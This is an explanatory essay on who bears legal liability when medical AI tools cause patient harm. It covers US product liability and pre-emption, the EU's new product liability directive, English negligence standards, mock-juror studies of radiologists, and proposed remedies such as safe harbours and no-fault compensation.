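A patient can sue the developer for negligence, but strict product liability would in principle be easier to establish. The patient would not have to prove carelessness, only that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. The defect can be in the design, manufacture or warnings. Suppose the tool wrongly recommended 4,500 mg for a patient with failing kidneys because the developer had trained it almost entirely on data from patients with healthy kidneys. She could argue that the design was defective, or that the developer should have warned users about the limited training data.

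A patient who brings a product liability claim would first have to persuade the court that software is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and American courts have often treated decision support as a service because the physician makes the decision. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha describe, the court dismissed design claims on the grounds that algorithms are not products and that liability could restrict free speech.

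A federal court took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, when it held that an AI chatbot can be a product in a design claim. Etkin and Joralemon report that the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal. The ruling is useful to patients who sue, but it came from one trial court at an early stage of the case and concerned a consumer chatbot.

The patient also has to identify the defect. Most states require her to describe a reasonable, safer design and show that the injury was foreseeable. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often fail because they can't show how or why the software produced an error. In the dosing case, the evidence would be in the developer's training data.

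Federal pre-emption blocks some claims because US law prevents states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this rule bars state-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

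Most AI devices have reached the US market through clearance, so pre-emption protects few of their makers. It also doesn't protect makers of decision support that is exempt from device regulation. The law is unsettled for devices authorised through a third route, which is for new products of low or moderate risk. The maker of the autonomous retinal software used this route.

The learned intermediary doctrine is a more important obstacle when a clinician reviews the output. Under this US rule, a maker of drugs or devices meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. Suppose the developer discloses in the manual that it did not test the dosing tool on patients with kidney disease, but the oncologist hasn't read it. The patient would probably lose a claim that the developer failed to warn her, and she would have to sue the oncologist. The doctrine doesn't protect a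 developer that gave the oncologist an inadequate warning, and it isn't a defence to a claim that the design was defective.

Etkin and Joralemon argue that the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect developers when AI advises a clinician, but not when a chatbot advises a patient directly. In a lawsuit over direct advice filed in July 2026, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). If a doctor had reviewed the advice and passed it on, OpenAI could have argued that it had a duty to warn only the doctor, so clinician review can protect the developer as well as the patient.

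Whether the developer deserves this protection depends on what the clinician can check. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* points out that the doctrine assumes a physician can apply general warnings to an individual patient. When a language model produces false evidence in fluent prose, the developer may be better able than the physician to detect the error. The trials with planted errors support this objection. But an oncologist can recognise a fivefold dose without understanding the model, so the doctrine is still defensible when the error is that visible.

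### Contracts between hospitals and developers

The licence for the tool may also determine who finally pays. If a court awarded the patient $2 million and held the hospital and the developer equally responsible, each would ordinarily pay $1 million. But if the hospital had agreed in the licence to indemnify the developer (cover its losses), the hospital would pay the full $2 million. The patient is not a party to the licence and can usually still sue either the hospital or the developer.

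Mello and Guha recommend contracts under which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals can get these terms because many developers are competing for their business. A small hospital that depends on one supplier of records software probably has less bargaining power.

Negotiations over more autonomous AI seem harder. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek that health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will be responsible for agents (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said providers are still the liable party in most states. The American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on those able to understand and prevent the risk, and doctors are seeking a liability shield (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield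 from AI mistakes*).

Some companies already accept part of the risk. The maker of the retinal software carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries arising from its system. Tanner reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance. Both systems are designed to act without a clinician approving each case, so the companies have less opportunity to blame a clinician for an injury.

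### The few decided cases

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Some were outside healthcare, and few concerned AI. Courts didn't appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a badly designed screen could influence a later case about a machine learning model.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is the closest case to a reviewed recommendation. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed that result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the output or reached the right answer themselves, but it did not decide whether they had been negligent.

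The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the software licence gave the physicians final responsibility for decisions and the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law. The patient had no part in negotiating the licence. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* takes the case as evidence that contracts can help a developer's defence, and suggests that marketing and training materials should say AI does not replace independent medical judgment.

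Developers can also be liable when their software misleads its users. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. The court upheld the claim that the software was defective. By the same reasoning, the dosing tool's developer could be liable if the screen showed 900 mg while the program ordered 4,500 mg, because a reviewer relying on the screen could not have caught the error.

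In other cases, the parties are still gathering evidence. Two patients had strokes after sinus surgery with TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. One alleges that the system gave the surgeon inaccurate positions, which led to a carotid artery injury. The maker, Acclarent, had added AI features to TruDi in 2021. Its parent company says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

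In September 2026 a Texas appeal court rejected a request from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted documents, according to the Asharq Al-Awsat article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The court did not decide whether the AI system had caused an injury. The ruling matters because documents about how a company tested its software may be a patient's only way to identify a defect.

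### Europe's new product liability law

In the European Union, physicians are liable for breaching their own duties but not for a device's technical faults as such, according to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*. A patient harmed by faulty software therefore often needs to bring a claim against its maker. Directive 2024/2853 makes such claims easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

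The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital computer or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use can count as a manufacturer. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product.

The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong dose would not necessarily prove that the dosing tool was defective, because even a good tool makes some errors.

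Getting evidence should be easier. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. In the dosing case, the patient could ask for records showing how many people with kidney disease were in the training data.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

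- The maker fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, which could include duties under the AI Act.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury.

If the defect is established and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. In technically complex cases, if the patient would still face excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

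The directive also limits how much clinician review can protect a maker from liability. If a defect and the oncologist's carelessness both caused the injury, the maker's liability to the patient stays the same, although national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital. The maker can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a licence like the one in *Sampson* would not protect a European developer from a product claim.

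Makers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. They can't use the defence that the defect appeared after sale if it came from a software update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and *Beyond Automation* notes that how it works in practice depends on how they do so. An EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country is late, a patient suing a company there must rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Products placed on the market before that deadline remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial software update can bring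 a product under the new ones.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but later withdrew it. The withdrawal probably made little difference to patients harmed by reviewed recommendations. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that the proposal treated a clinician acting on AI advice, such as an oncologist who approved the wrong dose, as an ordinary negligence case with no distinctive difficulties.

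### Must an English doctor defer to a better machine?

English law doesn't treat a doctor as negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. This rule comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraint. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the body of opinion must have a logical basis. An oncologist who gave 900 mg when the AI recommended 4,500 mg could cite colleagues who would have done the same. The patient could reply that the evidence for the higher dose had become too strong for those colleagues' view to be logical.

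Berz argues that a tool's better average performance does not by itself oblige doctors to use it or follow its recommendations. A duty to use it would require regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and enough information about the tool's data, purpose and limits. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool should have a reason beyond general unease, such as a patient unlike those it was designed for. A duty to follow a particular recommendation would also require that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it.

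Berz's main reason is that average accuracy is not enough to judge an individual case. A tool may do better than doctors overall but worse for a minority group, and it may outperform the average doctor but not the one being sued. The first point is strong, because if the developer had left patients with failing kidneys out of the data, an oncologist would have good reason to distrust the tool's dose for such a patient.

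The comparison with the individual doctor is less convincing because, as Berz explains, the legal standard is objective and doesn't vary with each doctor's ability. If a reasonably competent oncologist would follow the tool, one who overrides it can't escape liability just by claiming exceptional skill. That skill might help explain why a particular override was reasonable, but the oncologist would still have to give the explanation.

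Average performance also deserves some weight when the doctor and the tool disagree. Suppose the tool chooses the right dose for 90 of 100 patients and the oncologist for 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients, and the tool will be right about 18 of them. An oncologist with no particular reason to doubt the tool should usually follow it. But the oncologist will be right about the other eight, and information that the tool lacks, such as a new kidney test, could make the oncologist more likely than the tool to be right about an individual patient.

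Requiring the doctor to understand each recommendation also seems too strict. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they don't fully understand if trials show that patients do better on them. Good randomised evidence that the tool's doses save lives should count for more than an explanation of one dose, especially since Chanda's and Spitzer's trials suggest that plausible explanations can lead doctors to accept wrong advice. Berz acknowledges that tools for interpreting AI can overwhelm users, but still treats interpretability as a condition of the duty.

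Berz nevertheless concludes, persuasively, that English doctors have no general duty to follow AI. *Bolam* protects an oncologist who follows accepted practice, but *Bolitho* lets a court reject that practice if it becomes indefensible. In *Marriott v. West Midlands Health Authority*, the court was prepared to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests when the risk was small but the possible harm was serious. A court could reason similarly about a doctor who ignored a well-proven AI tool.

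Following the tool isn't a complete defence either. Berz argues that relying on a tool that NICE recommends would ordinarily be reasonable, but not if the doctor used it outside its intended purpose or ignored clinical signs that contradicted it. An oncologist who approved 4,500 mg despite a recent test showing kidney failure could be negligent even if NICE had recommended the program.

The outcome may depend on what the hospital recorded. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet*, an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court assessed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v. Neelakandan*, the court declined to do the same over a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks courts could apply the same principles to AI. If a hospital had a duty to keep the dosing tool's output and the oncologist's reasons but deleted them, a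 judge could infer that the missing records would have supported the patient.

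## How the fear of blame changes what clinicians do

Many doctors work with the possibility in mind that they will have to defend an AI-assisted decision in court, though few ever will. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so if a radiologist overrides a correct flag, the patient's lawyer can use those images as evidence.

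Such evidence is powerful because a missed finding looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is hard to convince lay jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that they can see themselves. An AI mark on the scan points out the abnormality before the patient is harmed.

### Missing what the AI found

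Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much that mark matters in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. What the participants learned about the AI varied at random (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The table shows how many decided that the radiologist had breached the duty of care (Xi and Shroff, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025).

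| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI found nothing either | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed something the AI had found was judged more harshly in both cases. The AI's agreement with the radiologist did not reliably lead to more lenient judgments, since the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

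Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. That would explain why a fifth group, who were told that half of the AI's alarms are false, sided with the patient less often. It explains the third row less well, because those jurors were told of a 1% error rate, which means that the AI is nearly always right when it clears a scan. They may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable program missed it.

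The same team then changed the radiologist's workflow in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Participants read a story about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. As AJMC (2026) describes the case, doctors then gave t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, which worsened the bleed and caused irreversible injury. About half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others learned that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study had 282 participants, and nearly 75% of those told of one reading found against the radiologist, compared with 53% of those told of two.

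The researchers did not test why participants judged a single reading more harshly. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports their suggestion that jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation, since the radiologist who read the scan once also rejected the AI's alarm. Participants may have thought that this radiologist made less effort.

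Both radiologists missed the bleed and both patients suffered the same injury, so the second reading reduced the blame without helping the patient in the story. It might help real patients by giving the radiologist an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, but a hospital could also adopt it mainly for legal protection. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower risk of liability.

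### The same dose with and without the AI's support

The radiologists in these studies all missed an abnormality. Tobia and colleagues' experiment with the two chemotherapy doses tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's treatment advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. The researchers included German physicians because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts instead of lay juries.

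The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | 900 mg, as the AI advised | 900 mg, against the AI's advice | 4,500 mg, as the AI advised | 4,500 mg, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

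In 2020 the AI's support raised Americans' ratings by about 1.2 points for either dose, but in 2023 it raised them by only 0.4. The earlier pattern did persist, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was about a third as large. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two online panels may have attracted different people.

The AI's advice most clearly affected how German physicians rated the unusual dose, which they rated as highly as the standard dose when the AI had recommended it. If court-appointed experts think similarly, a German oncologist who follows unorthodox AI advice may be legally safer than the traditional standard of care would suggest. But the sample of 248 came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts courts appoint.

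Americans judged an oncologist who wrongly accepted 4,500 mg slightly more leniently than one who wrongly rejected it, but this gap also shrank, from half a point in 2020 to 0.13 points in 2023, which could be chance. The ratings therefore only partly support the idea that following bad advice is safer for a doctor than rejecting good advice.

### From mock jurors to real juries

Short invented cases, or vignettes, let researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same, so they are good for testing whether that detail changes people's judgments. They are a poor guide to how often doctors will lose in court, because real jurors hear competing experts, see the scan and argue with each other, while participants in these studies read a brief account and answered alone.

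Deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller. Suppose 12 jurors are drawn at random from people who respond like those in the *Nature Health* study. About 95% of such juries would begin with a majority against the radiologist after a single reading, compared with about 47% after two readings. If the initial majority usually persuaded the rest, the workflow would matter even more than it does in individual votes. But a good defense expert might remove most of the difference by explaining why the bleed was hard to see.

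Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect the size of a settlement. The vignettes also begin after the injury, so they don't show how often patients are harmed. A doctor's total risk depends on that as well as on how people judge the doctor afterwards, and following an accurate tool could reduce injuries.

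### When the public blames the hospital

Hospitals also have reasons to care how involved a doctor appears to be. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible a hospital was for a medical injury and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. In a study of 299 people, mostly British, the hospital's average responsibility rating was 5.80 when AI acted alone, 5.10 when a physician and AI worked together, and 4.67 when a physician acted alone.

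Another study, of 602 people, compared three kinds of collaboration between physicians and AI. Ratings of the hospital's responsibility were 5.68 for autonomous collaboration, 5.38 for sequential and 4.87 for interactive, compared with 5.59 for AI alone and 4.82 for a physician alone. Only interactive collaboration reduced the rating to about the level for a physician alone. The Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, attributes the benefit to physicians actively collaborating with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

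The evidence on lawsuits is weaker. The average likelihood of legal action was 4.62 for AI alone and 4.09 for interactive collaboration, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The published measures cover only the hospital, so they can't show whether people blamed the physician more when they blamed the hospital less.

These results give a hospital a reason to make physicians' involvement visible. It might give physicians time to examine each case, or take the much cheaper step of adding a line to every report stating that a physician reviewed the AI's findings.

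### What the endocrinologist stands to lose

An endocrinologist who thinks a flagged nodule is a harmless cyst can err by doing a biopsy when the nodule is benign or by overriding a correct flag. The unnecessary biopsy takes the endocrinologist a few minutes and rarely leads to a lawsuit, but the patient goes through the needle and the worry, with a small chance that an unclear result will lead to an unnecessary operation. Overriding a correct flag delays the patient's treatment and exposes the endocrinologist to a lawsuit in which the flag is evidence.

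The table gives these costs invented values.

| Mistake | Cost to the patient | Cost to the endocrinologist |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy of a benign nodule | 1 | 0.1 |
| Override of a flag on a cancer | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the endocrinologist sees 100 nodules like this one, and five are cancers. Ordering a biopsy for all of them does 95 units of harm to the patients in total and 9.5 to the endocrinologist. Overriding every flag does 50 units of harm to the patients and 50 to the endocrinologist. The endocrinologist is therefore better off ordering all the biopsies, 95 of them needless, even though overriding the flags would do the patients less harm overall.

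The threshold formula for treatment, p* = H / (H + B), gives the same result for any probability of cancer. For the patient, a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1/11, or about 9%. For the endocrinologist, the threshold is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. Between 1% and 9%, a doctor who wants to avoid blame will order a biopsy that leaves the patient worse off on average.

Making the endocrinologist examine the scan twice would help only a little. If the penalty for a wrong override fell in proportion to the mock jurors' verdicts, from 75% to 53%, the endocrinologist's threshold would rise from 1% to 1.4%. Increasing both penalties by the same proportion would not change the threshold, because it depends on their ratio.

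*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* illustrates what could happen if doctors followed every AI alarm on brain scans. Residents (doctors still in specialist training) missed 12 bleeds, and the AI caught six of them. The AI also raised 101 false alarms, for example over calcium deposits and thickened membranes. Residents who accepted every alarm would have found six more bleeds and reported 101 that weren't there. The senior radiologists had missed none of the bleeds that the AI flagged, so accepting every alarm would only have added errors to their reports.

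Thirty-seven of the false alarms were on scans ordered to distinguish a bleed from a stroke caused by a blocked artery. A false report of bleeding could lead doctors to withhold t-PA from a patient who needs it. The mock jurors in the *Nature Health* study considered only the opposite mistake.

Fear of blame can also help patients. Physicians in several trials did not follow correct AI recommendations, and some pressure to follow an accurate tool might have improved their decisions. The pressure does more harm when most of the alarms that clinicians doubt are false. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, argues in the Penn State release that radiologists already have too much reason to go along with AI, and that this leads to follow-up tests and anxiety for patients.

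These incentives are more certain than the size of their effect on clinicians. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot in which six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times with sham AI results, some deliberately wrong. The researchers told them in one condition that the AI results would be kept, and in another that the results would be deleted. A larger study comparing these two conditions could measure how much a permanent record affects what radiologists report.

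### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies people's work with automated systems, used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest a system's failure, who takes the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the organisations that designed and deployed the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

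The endocrinologist can easily end up in this position. Suppose the software misreads a solid cancer as a cyst, and the endocrinologist approves the report after a few seconds on a morning when the hospital has booked 40 scans. The company chose how to train the software and the hospital set the schedule, but the endocrinologist signed the report.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that people may take on some of the blame when an AI system can't be held at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. The jurors could first assign fault to the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI itself. Of the jurors, 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a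 legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, leaving out the AI. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim.

Part of this shift may be arithmetic. If a juror first assigns 20% of the blame to the AI, 40% to the company, 30% to the user and 10% to the victim, then removing the AI and keeping the other shares in proportion raises the user's share to 37.5% and the victim's to 12.5%, even if the juror is no harsher towards the user. The wide range is a reason to treat the result with caution, and a licensed physician may attract more blame than an ordinary chatbot user.

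The case for keeping a clinician responsible is that a patient might otherwise have nobody to hold to account. A named doctor can explain what happened, apologise, and lose a licence for serious carelessness. A patient who must sue a software company has to find a defect in a program that few people can inspect. Removing the doctor's liability without giving it to someone else would protect the doctor but leave the patient worse off.

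This is a good reason to have someone who must answer to the patient, but that person doesn't have to pay for every failure. The endocrinologist could explain the missed cancer while the hospital or the developer paid the compensation. How much blame is fair depends on whether the clinician had the knowledge, time and authority to catch the error. An oncologist who approves a dose five times too high without looking deserves more blame than an endocrinologist who trusts a plausible reading on an overloaded morning.

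### Whom each remedy would make careful

Moving liability to the hospital would put the cost on the institution that buys the tool and sets the pace of work. If rushed reviews lead to expensive claims, the hospital has a reason to book 25 scans instead of 40. It can also compare error rates across all its doctors, which an individual endocrinologist can't do. But the hospital would still pay for missed cancers and hardly ever for needless biopsies, some of which bring in fees. It might therefore make excessive caution worse by ordering its doctors to biopsy every flagged nodule.

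Nguyen and colleagues also propose joint and several liability for cases where a company deploys generative AI without reasonable care. This lets the victim collect full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a jury finds a hospital 30% at fault for a patient's $1 million injury and a bankrupt developer 70% at fault. If each owes only its own share, the patient receives only the hospital's $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays the full $1 million. The rule gives hospitals a strong reason to choose solvent suppliers, but it can be harsh on a hospital whose own fault was slight.

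The **developer** could bear a greater share of the liability as its system becomes more autonomous. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that legal frameworks need to deal with liability spread across clinicians, developers and hospitals as this happens. The maker of the autonomous retinal software already accepts liability for injuries arising from its system, so the company that can improve the software pays for its errors.

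If a clinician's signature sharply reduced a developer's liability, the developer would benefit from getting one, however brief the review. For example, a developer that pays all of a $1 million award when its software acts alone but only 20% when a clinician signs would save $800,000. The developer's share could instead depend on how often clinicians catch the tool's errors in tests. If they catch only a third, the developer might remain responsible for most of the harm even when a clinician signs. But a developer that pays only for missed disease can protect itself by making the software flag more healthy people, so the tests must also count false alarms.

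Safe harbours would address clinicians' fear of blame directly. A law could protect a doctor who recorded an independent reading, considered the AI's output and gave a reason for the final decision, even if that decision turned out to be wrong. In the nodule example, the endocrinologist's penalty for a wrong override would have to fall from 10 to 1 to match the patient's threshold of 9%. The protection should cover accepting the AI's output as well as overriding it, or doctors would favour overriding. California's vetoed bill on overrides would similarly have protected clinicians from retaliation by employers.

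A safe harbour based on doctors' notes could lead them to focus on the record instead of the patient. For example, a hospital could supply a standard sentence to justify every override. The safe harbour is harder to abuse if it depends on the software's own log of the clinician's first reading and review time. A patient whose cancer is diagnosed late also needs another source of compensation, because the safe harbour would protect the doctor from liability.

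No-fault compensation would supply that money by paying injured patients from a fund without requiring them to prove negligence. The endocrinologist could then discuss a missed cancer more openly, and the patient would not have to find a defect in the software. Someone would still have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. A fund financed by equal contributions would give no one an incentive to be more careful, since a hospital with many injuries would pay the same as one with few. Charging hospitals and developers according to their records would restore some of that incentive.

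The best combination seems to be protecting clinicians who document their review and making the hospital and developer pay, because each party would then answer for what it controls. None of these remedies makes anyone pay much for small harms such as needless biopsies. The hospital would have to count these harms itself and report them to its doctors alongside missed cancers.

### Malpractice insurers

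Insurers can change clinicians' behaviour before courts or legislatures do. Tacconelli and colleagues note that malpractice norms may reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' risk management.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, from the insurer The Doctors Company, suggests that AI could assemble a patient's records into an imaging plan, reduce unnecessary scans and leave the radiologist more time for patients. It also warns that these uses may have consequences that aren't yet fully apparent. General advice like this doesn't tell an endocrinologist whether a policy would pay after the software caused an injury. Before relying on the policy, the endocrinologist should ask whether it covers unreviewed AI outputs, requires a record of each override, and covers losses that the hospital has agreed to pay on a developer's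 behalf.

An insurer that wanted to reduce claims might offer a lower premium to radiologists who read scans before seeing the AI's result. It might also advise them to follow up every alarm, because it pays claims over missed bleeds but not the cost of extra scans.
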